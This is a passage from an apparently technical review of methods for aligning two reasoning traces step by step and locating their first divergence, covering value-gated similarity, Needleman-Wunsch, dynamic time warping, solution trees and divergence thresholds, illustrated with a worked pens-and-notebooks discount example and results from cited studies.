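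In Frias's audit, an NLI model reached an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of texts but 0.533 on another, written in a separate session. The second set had only 40 rewrites, and the confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may be useless or moderately good. Neither study tested arithmetic. For A4 and B3, an NLI model has to compute that 10% off 56 isn't 46, or at least detect that the two final amounts can't both be right.

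### Comparing the computed values

If each step has a numerical result, a program can ignore the wording and compare the results. *FinChain* counts two results as equal if they differ by at most 5% of the reference value. For a reference result r and a candidate result s, the test is

m = 1 if |s − r| / |r| ≤ 0.05, and m = 0 otherwise.

A2 and B1 both have the result 20, so they are correctly judged to match (m = 1). The results of A4 and B3 differ by 4.40, or 8.7% of 50.40, so they are correctly judged not to match (m = 0).

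The 5% tolerance comes from financial auditing, where smaller deviations often don't matter, and it allows for rounding. But it can hide mistakes. If one trace takes 10% off a pre-discount total of T dollars and the other takes off ten dollars, the results are 0.9T and T − 10. These differ by less than 5% for any total between about 69 and 182 dollars, so the test would miss the same mistake in a slightly larger order. At a total of exactly 100 dollars, both results are 90, and even a test with no tolerance would miss it.

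A program can catch that coincidence by comparing formulas instead of values. It checks whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. By this test, 0.9 × T and T − 0.1 × T are equal, while 0.9 × T and T − 10 are not, even though they agree at T = 100. *FinChain* mentions SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, as an alternative way to compare results. But comparing formulas works only if the steps state them. A4 gives only its result, so a parser would have to guess the formula.

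Value comparison also depends on how a parser extracts the results. *FinChain* prompts its parsing model to extract one result per step, usually the last number. For B2 that is 56, so B2 matches A3 but not A1. *FinChain* also instructs the model to remove percent signs without changing the number. A rate written as "10%" then becomes 10, while the same rate written as "0.1" stays 0.1, which would produce a false divergence. If the reference value is 0, the formula divides by zero.

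### FinChain's gate

Equal values aren't enough either, because two unrelated steps can have the same result. A price of 20 dollars and a journey of 20 minutes would pass the test for values. *FinChain* therefore multiplies the value test by the cosine:

g(a, b) = cos(u, v) × m.

The value test sets the score to 0 if the results differ, however similar the texts are, and otherwise the score is the cosine. A4–B3 therefore scores 0, while A2–B1 keeps its cosine. The test doesn't set a minimum for the cosine, so a loosely related pair with equal values gets a middling score, and the procedure still needs a threshold to decide whether that counts as a match.

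The paper also tests a softer version, 0.85 × cos(u, v) + 0.15 × m, in which differing results lower the score without making it 0. Suppose an encoder gave A2–B1 a cosine of 0.70 and A4–B3 a cosine of 0.90. The soft scores would be 0.745 and 0.765, so A4–B3, the pair with different results, would still score slightly higher.

| Comparison | A2–B1 (same inference) | A4–B3 (different inferences) |
|---|---|---|
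| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| First differing token | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Cosine of embeddings | Probably high | Probably high |
| Two-way entailment | Yes, given the question | No, given the earlier steps |
| Value within 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Gated score | The cosine | 0 |

*FinChain* tested these scores against financial experts' ratings of the reasoning in 100 solutions, from five models answering 20 questions each. It combined each solution's step scores into one number using time warping, which keeps the steps in order. The rank correlation with the expert ratings was 0.640 for the gated version and 0.592 for the soft one, compared with 0.434 for ROUGE-L and 0.287 for BERTScore, which matches individual words by their embeddings. Requiring values to match exactly, instead of within a tolerance, lowered the gated version's correlation to 0.54.

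The gate's advantage over the soft version is less certain. The soft version had a slightly higher Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data (0.515 compared with 0.492). The ratings also apply to whole solutions, so they don't measure how often the gate is right about an individual pair of steps.

The gate handles steps without a checkable value poorly, such as "Let x be the price before the discount" or "So the function must be increasing". The parser assigns these steps "null". If the program treats two nulls as equal, the gate opens for every such pair and the score is just their cosine similarity. "The function must be increasing" and "The function must not be increasing" could then match. If the program treats nulls as unequal, every such pair scores 0, even when the steps are identical. The choice matters little for financial calculations, where most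 steps produce a number, but it could determine most of the results for proofs or commonsense questions. Steps without values need another test, such as entailment or a judge model.

The gate also rejects matches between later steps that carry a mistake forward. If both traces then halved the bill, the two halvings would score 0 because their results would still differ by 8.7%. This doesn't hide the first divergence, but it leaves fewer matching steps after it, which makes the rest of the traces harder to align.

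### One score for a whole trace

Some methods skip the comparison of individual pairs across the traces. The Alignment Score, from *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compares how the steps within one trace relate to each other with how the steps within a reference trace do. It applies an NLI model to each pair of steps in a trace, which gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, and calculates the entropy of those probabilities:

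H(i, j) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

The entropy is low when the NLI model is confident and high when it is unsure. A trace with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and dividing their entropies by the total gives a distribution P. The reference trace gives a distribution Q in the same way. With M = (P + Q)/2, the method calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and turns it into a score out of 100:

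D = ½ KL(Q‖M) + ½ KL(P‖M), and S = 100 × (1 − D).

*Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the score that used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two traces directly. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the score could fall below 0. The newer version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is bounded and more stable.

A high Alignment Score is weak evidence that two particular steps agree, because the method never compares a step of one trace with a step of the other. Entropy also doesn't depend on which relation the NLI model found. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.57 whether the 0.90 is for entailment or for contradiction. The score could therefore stay the same if a step changed from supporting an earlier step to contradicting it.

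The score also doesn't show where two traces differ. Suppose a three-step reference has entropies of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. One trace has 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same pairs, and another has 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Both score about 93.9 with base-2 logarithms, even though entropy is higher than in the reference for pair 2–3 in the first trace and pair 1–3 in the second.

The method also assumes that both traces have the same number of steps. Trace A has four steps and trace B has three, which gives six pairs and three pairs, so the method can't compare them without an additional rule. A two-step trace has only one pair, whose share after normalisation is always 1, so the formula should give every such trace a score of 100. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* describes its one-hop chains as having a single entropy value, yet reports average scores between 75 and 82 for them, which the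 published formula doesn't explain.

The Alignment Score may still be useful for comparing models or choosing among several answers, since neither requires knowing where a trace went wrong. Across eight models, the average score had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the MATH benchmark, although stronger models may just do better on both. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled traces improved accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points over self-consistency, which chooses the most common answer.

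Averages of pair scores have the same limitation. If three matched pairs score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.7 whether the poor match comes first or last. Finding the first divergence requires keeping the score of every candidate pair. For the example, these scores form a table of four rows and three columns. *FinChain*'s gated scores form such a table before the method reduces them to one number.

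## Matching the steps in order

A table of pairwise scores doesn't show which steps correspond, because one step can resemble several others. The scores below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern of sentence embeddings, where steps on the same topic score high even when their results differ.

| | B1 (notebooks 20) | B2 (pens 36, total 56) | B3 (discount, 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (pens 36) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
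| A2 (notebooks 20) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A3 (total 56) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A4 (discount, 50.40) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The correct alignment still links A1 and A3 to B2, A2 to B1, and A4 to B3. It's hard to find because two steps link to the same step and two links cross. Alignment methods make different assumptions about order, omitted steps and merged steps, so they give different answers for this table.

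### Pairing by position and pairing greedily

The simplest method pairs the first step with the first, the second with the second, and so on. It assumes both traces contain the same steps in the same order. In the example, it pairs A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3 and leaves A4 unpaired. All three pairs are wrong. An extra remark at the start of one trace would shift every later pair in the same way.

Ji, Chen and colleagues tested a strict form of this idea in *SALA* (2026), a method for choosing worked examples to put in a prompt. SALA turns each question into a sequence of operations, such as selecting a set or doing arithmetic, and looks for solved questions with similar sequences. Replacing its flexible alignment with exact matching from the first operation onwards lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.6 points for one model and 1.8 for another. In one case, the example with the longest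 exact match shared five of seven operations with the question but had no percentage step, and the model then left out the tax. The losses were small, and the evidence against pairing by position is indirect because the study compared different questions rather than two traces for one question.

Greedy matching takes the highest similarity score in the table, pairs those two steps, removes them and repeats. Here it matches A2–B1 (0.90), then A4–B3 (0.85), then A1–B2 (0.75). This leaves A3 unmatched, although B2 contains the total. This version ignores order and allows omissions, but it can't represent a merged step.

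A greedy method that preserves order can do worse. It would start at the top of trace A and pair A1 with B2, the step most similar to A1. Because B1 comes before B2, A2 could no longer be matched to B1. Only B3 would remain for A2 and A3, and neither resembles it. The first match therefore rules out two good pairs, and the method cannot undo it.

### Needleman-Wunsch

The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm avoids such early commitments by finding the alignment with the highest total score. Biologists first used it to compare the amino acids of two proteins, but it works on any two sequences whose elements can be scored against each other. *Parallel Needleman-Wunsch on CUDA to measure word similarity based on phonetic transcriptions* (2025), for example, applies it to the sounds of French words such as "puissance" and "nuance". The algorithm assumes that corresponding elements come in the same order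 and that each has at most one partner. It allows omissions from either sequence but subtracts a penalty from the score for them.

Let s(aᵢ, bⱼ) be the score for pairing two steps and g the gap penalty, a negative number added for each step without a partner. F(i, j) is the best total for the first i steps of one trace and the first j steps of the other:

F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), F(i−1, j) + g, F(i, j−1) + g },

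with F(0, 0) = 0, F(i, 0) = i × g and F(0, j) = j × g. The three options are to pair the two steps, to leave aᵢ unmatched, or to leave bⱼ unmatched. Each cell depends only on three neighbours, so a program can fill the table row by row instead of trying every alignment. Four steps and three steps allow only 35 alignments, but two traces of 191 paragraphs allow more than 10¹¹³.

In the example, the match score is the similarity minus 0.5, so pairs with a similarity below 0.5 lower the total, and g is −0.2.

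| F | Start | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| A1 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| A2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| A3 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A4 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In the cell for A2 and B1, for example, pairing the two steps gives −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20. Leaving A2 unmatched gives 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and leaving B1 unmatched gives −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60. The cell keeps the highest of these, 0.20.

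Tracing back from the bottom right to see how each value arose gives the alignment. The 0.75 came from pairing A4 with B3, the 0.40 before it from pairing A3 with B2, and the 0.20 before that from pairing A2 with B1. This leaves A1 unmatched, and the total is −0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.75. The next-best alignment, which leaves A2 unmatched instead, scores 0.40.

A reader who starts from the top now finds that A1 has no counterpart and concludes that the traces diverge at the price of the pens. This is a false divergence, because B2 contains that price. The reader also misses the real divergence at A4, because A4 and B3 have a similarity of 0.85 and look like a good match. The first mistake occurs because the algorithm couldn't pair A1 with B2 without giving up better pairs. In the second, A4 and B3 are correctly paired, but their score doesn't reflect the results.

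A larger gap penalty leaves fewer steps unmatched but produces more weak pairs, which a later check has to reject. If the algorithm doesn't pair two steps, it may have to leave both unmatched, which adds 2g to the alignment score. With g = −0.2, pairing them is better whenever their similarity is above 0.10, so even unrelated steps can end up together. With g = −0.05, their similarity has to be above 0.40.

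### Pricing a long detour

One trace often contains several consecutive steps that the other lacks, such as a check of an earlier calculation. If the penalty for each unmatched step is fixed, five in a row receive the same total penalty as five scattered ones. The algorithm may therefore split the check if a step in the middle happens to resemble a step in the other trace, because it can pair the two.

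An affine gap penalty lowers the total score less for one long gap than for several short ones with the same number of unmatched steps. The first unmatched step in a gap adds gₒ to the total, and each further step adds a smaller penalty gₑ, so a gap of L steps adds gₒ + (L − 1)gₑ. With invented values of gₒ = −0.3 and gₑ = −0.05, five unmatched steps lower the total by 0.5 if they are consecutive and by 1.5 if they are all separate.

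The program now has to know whether a gap is already open, which takes three tables instead of one. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, give the recurrences in this form:

M(i, j) = s(aᵢ, bⱼ) + max{ M(i−1, j−1), X(i−1, j−1), Y(i−1, j−1) }

X(i, j) = max{ M(i, j−1) + gₒ, X(i, j−1) + gₑ, Y(i, j−1) + gₒ }

Y(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j) + gₒ, Y(i−1, j) + gₑ, X(i−1, j) + gₒ }

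M holds the best totals for alignments that end with a pair, X for those that end with an unmatched step of the second trace, and Y for those that end with an unmatched step of the first.

Affine gap penalties should make it clearer where a detour begins and ends. But they also give only a small penalty for skipping a long passage, which may contain the mistake that led one trace to a different answer. A procedure that uses them still has to check the steps inside each gap.

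### Adding the results

A program can find the difference between A4 and B3 by comparing their results, either before or after the alignment. *FinChain*'s gated score compares them before, setting the similarity to 0 if the results differ. The match score for A4–B3 is then −0.5, which is worse than the total of −0.4 for two gaps, so Needleman-Wunsch leaves both steps unmatched and the disagreement about the discount appears as two gaps.

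If the program instead aligns the steps by similarity alone and then compares the results within each pair, A4 and B3 stay paired. A2–B1 and A3–B2 pass the check, and A4–B3 fails because its results, 50.40 and 46, differ. Either way, A1 is unmatched and the first reported divergence is false.

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, used the second approach to label steps as right or wrong without human annotators. They used the labels to train a discriminator, a small model that scores candidate next steps while a language model writes a solution. For each task, they sampled roughly 100,000 solutions with wrong final answers and aligned them with reference solutions using Needleman-Wunsch, with cosine distance between step embeddings to measure how much two steps differ.

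Their program then reads each alignment from the start. If a reference step is missing from the sampled solution, the program adds it to the correct part of the solution and continues. If the sampled solution has an extra step, the program records that step as wrong, records the next reference step as the right alternative, and continues. If two steps are paired, it compares the values after their equals signs and continues if they match. Otherwise it records the error and stops, so that everything before a recorded error is correct. For tasks without numbers, it instead checks whether the two steps entail each other.

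This treats the same gap differently depending on which trace is the reference. If trace A is the reference, A1 is missing from trace B and the program continues. If trace B is the reference, A1 is an extra step, and the program labels a correct calculation as wrong. Comparing values also assumes that each step has one result. Suppose A3 read "36 + 20 = 56". The only equals sign in B2 comes before 36, so the program would compare 36 with 56 and stop at B2, one step before the real mistake.

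The labels were good enough to be useful for training. The discriminator raised a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 model's accuracy on GSM8K to 34.3%, from 26.9% when the model always chose the most probable token. But training can tolerate some wrong labels if most are right, so this result doesn't show how often the program stopped at the true first error.

### Time warping

Dynamic time warping allows one step to match several in the other trace. It comes from speech recognition, where one speaker may stretch a sound that another says quickly. According to *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (2026), dynamic time warping belongs to the same family as Needleman-Wunsch and the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. All three use the same style of recursion with different penalties.

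Time warping looks for the cheapest path through the table of pairs. The path has to begin with the first step of both traces and end with the last step of both. It can never go back, and each move advances by one step in one trace or in both. If D(i, j) is the distance between two steps, the cost of the best path to that pair is

γ(i, j) = D(i, j) + min{ γ(i−1, j), γ(i, j−1), γ(i−1, j−1) }.

The important difference from Needleman-Wunsch is that every step has at least one partner, so there are no gaps and no gap penalty. When the path advances in only one trace, it pairs the new step with the current step of the other trace, which already has a partner.

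If the distance is 1 minus the similarity, the path with the smallest total distance in the example is A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2, A4–B3, with a total of 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.00. It uses B1 twice, although B2 is the step that contains two inferences. The correct matches A1–B2 and A2–B1 cross, so a path that never goes back can't contain both. A program that compares results along this path would find 36 for A1 and 20 for B1 and report the same false divergence as before.

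Time warping keeps steps in order, so it can handle a reordering only by accepting some bad pairs, although *FinChain* describes it as tolerant of "small reordering". Time warping does handle merged steps. If trace A priced the notebooks first, the best path would correctly pair the notebooks with B1, both the pens and the total with B2, and the discount with B3.

Omitted steps are harder to detect with time warping. If one trace contains a step that the other lacks, time warping matches that step to a neighbour of the missing one. The only sign of the omission is then a low similarity between the two, which may not appear if they are about the same topic.

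*ELASTIC* (2026) matches a log of events in a football game, such as passes and shots, to frames of player-tracking data. It allows gaps, so events and frames can stay unmatched. It also allows repeated matches, because two events can happen at the same moment, as when a player passes with the first touch. For these cases, it extends Needleman-Wunsch with a move that assigns a second event to the same frame for a penalty of 0.1.

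For reasoning traces, this would allow both merged and omitted steps, but it still couldn't match steps whose order is swapped between the traces. With the example's scores and a repeat penalty of 0.1, pairing both A1 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for leaving A1 unmatched, so the method would wrongly pair A1 with B1. If the notebooks came first in trace A, it would again find the correct alignment, with a total of 1.10.

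*Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) uses time warping to locate a disagreement between two traces, so that a model can write a new continuation from that point. For each step of the first trace, it takes the highest similarity sᵢ among the partners that time warping assigned. It then scores every boundary k between the m steps:

J(k) = (√(k(m − k)) / m) × (mean of s₁, …, sₖ − mean of sₖ₊₁, …, sₘ).

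J is high when the steps before the boundary match well and the steps after it match badly. The square root favours boundaries near the middle, so one poor match at either end has less influence. The method therefore looks for a lasting drop in similarity. This makes it less likely to stop at a rephrased sentence, but also less suited to finding a small mistake in otherwise parallel traces. It stores the boundary both as a character offset and as a share of the steps.

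The rule's result depends on which alignment supplies the similarities. Time warping gives the example's four steps similarities of 0.55, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85. J is then highest at k = 2, between the notebooks step and the total step, where nothing has gone wrong. The correct alignment, with A4's similarity set to 0 because the results differ, gives 0.75, 0.90, 0.70 and 0. J is then highest at k = 3, just before the discount step.

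### Which algorithm trains better models

Gulluk and Gevaert compared the two algorithms as training signals. They trained a model to answer questions about medical images, using reasoning written by other models as the reference. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only the output format and the final answer. Others also rewarded reasoning that aligned well with the reference, as measured by Needleman-Wunsch, time warping or both.

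| Reward in addition to format and final answer | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.659 |
| Needleman-Wunsch | 0.672 |
| Time warping | 0.689 |
| Both | 0.676 |

Time warping did better than Needleman-Wunsch on five of the six benchmarks, but about half of the average difference came from SLAKE-VQA, where it scored 0.817 against 0.767. Gulluk and Gevaert also changed the scoring along with the algorithm. They used Euclidean distance for time warping, but for Needleman-Wunsch they used cosine similarity, a penalty for pairs below a threshold, and affine gaps.

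The result is weak evidence about which algorithm is better at finding a divergence, because a reward is one number for the whole trace. Gaps may not help in a reward, but a reader may still need them to find the step that one trace left out.

### When the order differs

The example needs an alignment in which B2 matches both A1 and A3 and the links can cross. One way to get it is to match each step of trace A to the most similar step in trace B, regardless of position, and to allow several steps to share a match. A1 and A3 then match B2, A2 matches B1, and A4 matches B3.

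Comparing results now gives the right answer, as long as the parser keeps both of B2's results. A1 matches B2's 36, A2 matches B1's 20, A3 matches B2's 56, and A4 doesn't match B3. If the parser kept only B2's last result, the comparison would again report a false divergence at A1.

The next table shows which steps each method pairs with the steps of trace A. It also shows the first divergence found by comparing the results within each pair and counting every gap as a divergence. B2 keeps both results throughout.

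| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | First reported divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position | B1 | B2 | B3 | None | A1 |
| Greedy, one-to-one, any order | B2 | B1 | None | B3 | A3 |
| Needleman-Wunsch | None | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 |
| Needleman-Wunsch with repeats | B1 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 |
| Time warping | B1 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 |
| Best match, shared, any order | B2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A4 |

Order-preserving methods would still miss a match if B2 were split into two steps. The pens would come before the notebooks in trace A and after them in trace B, so Needleman-Wunsch could pair only one of the two prices and would leave the other unmatched in both traces.

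Long traces may repeat a calculation as a check, and if the matching ignores order, an early step in one trace could match the repetition in the other instead of the original. A trace with the conclusion first and the justification afterwards could also look the same as one where the conclusion is derived. Every step has a best match, even when the other trace has no equivalent step, so finding omissions requires a minimum similarity. Matching each step of trace A to its closest step in trace B also misses any step of B that isn't the closest match for a step of A, so the matching has to run in both directions.

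A more cautious method would run Needleman-Wunsch first and then search the entire other trace for a match to each unmatched step. A1's best candidate is B2. Their similarity is 0.75 and both give 36, so the program would withdraw the gap, because a gap doesn't count if the other trace still contains the inference. Most of the alignment stays in order, since only the unmatched steps can be matched out of order. The search won't correct a step that already has a wrong partner, such as A1 when time warping pairs it with B1.

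In some subjects, the order of the steps is part of the reasoning. *ToxReason* (2026) asks models to explain how a chemical harms the body, from a molecular event to the adverse outcome. Listing a cause after its effect is a flaw, and an alignment that preserves order will penalise it. Needleman-Wunsch scores against the reference pathways had a Pearson correlation of 0.703 and a rank correlation of 0.837 with a judge model's ratings of the reasoning. These are again scores for whole answers, so they don't show whether the alignment correctly located the first divergence.

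### Walking down a tree of solutions

Another way to deal with order is to compare a trace with several correct solutions instead of one. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024) describes MWPTutor, a tutoring program for maths word problems that does this. A language model writes several solutions to a problem, with one calculation per step. The program discards those with arithmetic errors or the wrong final answer and merges the rest into a tree, so that solutions with the same opening steps share a branch until their steps differ.

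To find a student's first mistake, the program starts at the root of the tree and takes the student's steps one at a time. It checks whether each step contains the result of any calculation that could come next. If so, the program moves down to that calculation, using BERTScore to choose when several match. If none match, it reports that step as the first error. The researchers found that BERTScore couldn't do the matching alone. They suggest this was because the language model's step descriptions were long and BERT handles numbers and operations poorly.

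A tree for the pens problem could have one branch that prices the pens first, another that prices the notebooks first, and a third that discounts each item before adding. The program would then not report a false divergence for any of these solutions, but it still would for a correct solution missing from the tree, because it treats any step outside the tree as a mistake.

Merged steps cause a different problem. In trace B, B1 contains 20, so the program moves to the notebooks. B2 contains 36, so the program moves to the pens. The next result in the tree is 56, which appears in B3 as part of "56 − 10 = 46", so the program accepts B3 as the step that calculates the total. Trace B then ends before the program has compared any discount. The program doesn't report the mistake because it moves down only one calculation per student step and accepts a result wherever it appears in the text.

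Pal Chowdhury and colleagues evaluated the tutor's conversations rather than this alignment. MWPTutor with live access to GPT-4 led a simulated student to the correct answer on all 45 problems from the MathDial dataset, compared with 82% for GPT-4 prompted to act as a tutor. Many parts of the program could have contributed to this result.

### Testing step alignment against human alignments

*Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. They also built a maths tutor, which first looks for the error in a student's solution and then writes a reply. One way it finds the error is by aligning the student's solution with a reference solution.

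Daheim and colleagues' dataset has 1,002 solutions to 612 problems, in which teachers marked the first wrong step. Language models wrote the solutions, because work by real students is sensitive data. The wrong solutions came from MathDial, which sampled 50 solutions per problem from GPT-3.5 and kept the most common incorrect one. Daheim and colleagues added correct solutions for balance. The teachers could see the reference solution while marking. A second teacher also marked 10% of the solutions, and agreement was κ = 0.75, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. Solutions had about six steps on average, and most first errors were in the first three.

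The alignment is a modified Needleman-Wunsch. It uses the cosine similarity x of two steps, a threshold t and a gap penalty c. If x is at least t, the two steps count as an exact match, and

F(i, j) = F(i−1, j−1) + x.

Otherwise they can still be a near match, at a penalty of 1, or one of them can be a gap:

F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + x − 1, F(i−1, j) + c, F(i, j−1) + c }.

The printed algorithm doesn't guarantee a globally optimal result, although the paper describes it as one. When x reaches the threshold, the algorithm pairs the steps without checking whether a gap would give a higher total. It can therefore miss the best alignment when a trace repeats itself.

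Suppose the reference has the steps "The pens cost 36" and "The notebooks cost 20". The other trace has the same two steps with a restatement between them, "So that's 36 dollars for the pens". The reference's pens step has a similarity of 0.95 with the other trace's pens step and 0.85 with the restatement. The two notebook steps have a similarity of 0.95, and all other pairs have 0.30. With t = 0.8 and c = −0.1, the best alignment pairs the two pens steps and the two notebook steps and leaves the restatement as a gap, for a total of 0.95 − 0.10 + 0.95 = 1.80.

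The printed algorithm does not find this alignment. When it compares the restatement with the reference's pens step, their similarity of 0.85 is above the threshold, so it pairs them and stores −0.10 + 0.85 = 0.75. Leaving the restatement unmatched would have given 0.85. The final alignment totals 1.70 and matches the restatement instead of the original, so the trace's first step is treated as extra. A reader would see an early divergence between traces that agree completely. Taking the maximum of all three options in every cell would fix this, and the code the researchers ran may already do so.

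With one of the two embedding models, the penalty for near matches also means that they should almost never occur. A near match changes the total by x − 1 and two gaps change it by 2c, so with c = −0.1, a near match is better only if x is above 0.8. The best threshold for that model was also 0.8, so any such pair would already count as exact. A wrong step whose similarity to the right one is 0.75 would then appear as one missing step and one unnecessary step. One with a similarity of 0.95 would appear as a match, because this version doesn't compare results.

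Daheim and colleagues compared four ways of scoring pairs on 30 handmade alignments, choosing the best threshold and gap penalty for each scoring method.

| Score for a pair of steps | Accuracy of the alignment |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.6% |
| Same numerical result | 51.9% |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 58.2% |
| ROSCOE embeddings | 61.4% |

Embeddings did better than results alone, and the best ones came from a model trained on reasoning steps. But even that model misaligned almost four in ten steps. Random scores reached 43.6% accuracy, which suggests that the order constraint and the tuned penalties account for much of the performance. The sample is also small. If these solutions had about six steps each, the gap between the two embedding models is about six steps. The comparison doesn't include a score that combines embeddings with results, which the A4–B3 pair needs.

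The researchers also asked language models to give the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if the solution was correct. The best, Llama 3 70B, had a micro F1 score of 0.56 when given only the solution to check and 0.70 when also given a reference solution. GPT-3.5 went from 0.42 to 0.61, and Llama 2 70B from 0.17 to 0.48. Asking about one step at a time until the model found an error was usually no better.

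These scores can't be compared with the 61.4%, because they measure how well all the steps were paired, while the 61.4% measures how well the first error was chosen. Daheim and colleagues didn't measure how often step alignment found the first error that teachers had marked, so their study doesn't show whether alignment is better or worse than classification at finding it.

They did compare alignment with having a language model describe the error in words, using each as input for the tutor's replies. Teachers rated replies from GPT-3.5, acting as the tutor, in 40 conversations. The replies pointed out the root of the mistake 57.5% of the time with either method, compared with 30% with neither. They were factually correct 60.0% of the time with alignment and 62.5% with a description. They gave the student something to act on less often with alignment (27.5%) than with a description (45.0%).

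The raters agreed only weakly, with κ between 0.13 and 0.25. A language model acting as judge rated 62% of replies as pointing out the root of the mistake when the tutor received a description and 42% when it received an alignment, whereas the teachers saw no clear difference. The tutor also received the student's solution, so it could have recognised a mistake that the alignment had misplaced.

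## Setting the threshold that declares a divergence

Once a program has matched the steps, a rule has to decide which matches are too poor to count. The usual rule gives each step of one trace the score of its best match in the other, mᵢ = maxⱼ s(aᵢ, bⱼ), and reports the first step whose score falls below a threshold t:

first divergence = min{ i : mᵢ < t },

or "none" if every step passes. With the invented similarities for the pens-and-notebooks example, the best matches for A1 to A4 score 0.75, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85. The table shows what the rule reports from these scores, and from scores that drop to 0 when the results differ.

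| Threshold | Similarity alone | Similarity with a check of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | None | A4 |
| 0.72 | A3 | A3 |
| 0.80 | A1 | A1 |

If the program compares steps by similarity alone, no threshold correctly identifies A4 as the first divergence, because A4 scores higher than two steps that agree with trace B. If the program also checks the results, any threshold above 0 and up to 0.70 works. With a slightly higher threshold, the program reports A3 or A1 instead, and nothing in the output shows the error.

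### How small error rates add up

Suppose the traces first diverge at step k, and the comparison wrongly rejects each earlier step with probability p, independently of the others. The rule reaches step k only if it accepts all k − 1 steps before it, so the chance of a false alarm before step k is

1 − (1 − p)^(k−1).

With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 62%. The last column of the next table uses k = 191, the average number of paragraphs in the AIME traces that Chen, Wu and colleagues collected.

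| Chance of wrongly rejecting a step | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 17% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, p would have to be about 0.27% for k = 20 and 0.027% for k = 191.

Real errors aren't independent. *E-valuator* (2025), which describes a way to flag agent runs that are likely to fail, makes this point about the scores a verifier gives to successive steps. If one trace is terse throughout, for example, the comparison may reject many of its steps for the same reason. The errors then cluster in some traces, so fewer traces contain any. Whatever the dependence, the chance of a false alarm lies between p and (k − 1)p, or between 5% and 95% here.

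False alarms do more damage than misses because a false alarm stops the rule before it reaches the true divergence. If the rule misses the true divergence, it may still stop soon afterwards, at a step that inherits the difference. If p is the chance of a false alarm at each earlier step, q is the chance of a miss, and k is the step where the traces diverge, the rule finds exactly the right step with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − q). With p = 5%, q = 20% and k = 20, that is 30%. Eliminating misses would raise it to 38%, while reducing p to 1% would raise it to 66%. However, moving the threshold changes both rates, since lowering it reduces p and increases q.

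### Scores from pairs of correct traces

How often the rule stops early depends on how well the steps of two sound traces match. Sun and colleagues' study provides many match scores for correct traces in different languages (Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese). Six models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two sizes of Qwen3) each answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice academic questions), StrategyQA (yes/no commonsense questions) and SciBench (science problems, mostly numerical). The researchers kept only traces with correct answers, and dropped a question if a judge model found any of its correctly answered traces invalid.

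Raw cosines were unsuitable for a common threshold. On StrategyQA, the average cosine between unrelated sentences ranged from 0.157 for one pair of languages to 0.381 for another. The researchers therefore rescaled each cosine c within its language pair,

c′ = (c − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

and cut off the result at 0 and 1. The floor is the mean cosine between sentences from traces for different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their machine translations. If the ceiling is 0.94, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.57 with the lowest of those floors and 0.39 with the highest. The same raw score would pass a threshold of 0.5 in one language pair and fail it in the other.

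Rescaling makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. The floor comes from sentences about different questions. The difficult cases are steps that disagree about the same question, such as A4 and B3, which would score far above the floor.

A step can contain several sentences, so the matching has two levels. To score a pair of steps, the method finds each sentence's best match in the other step, averages the match scores in each direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It then repeats the calculation with steps in place of sentences to get S, the structural similarity of the two traces. If the scores in the pens-and-notebooks table were already rescaled, the best matches would average 0.80 for trace A and 0.83 for trace B, so S would be 0.82.

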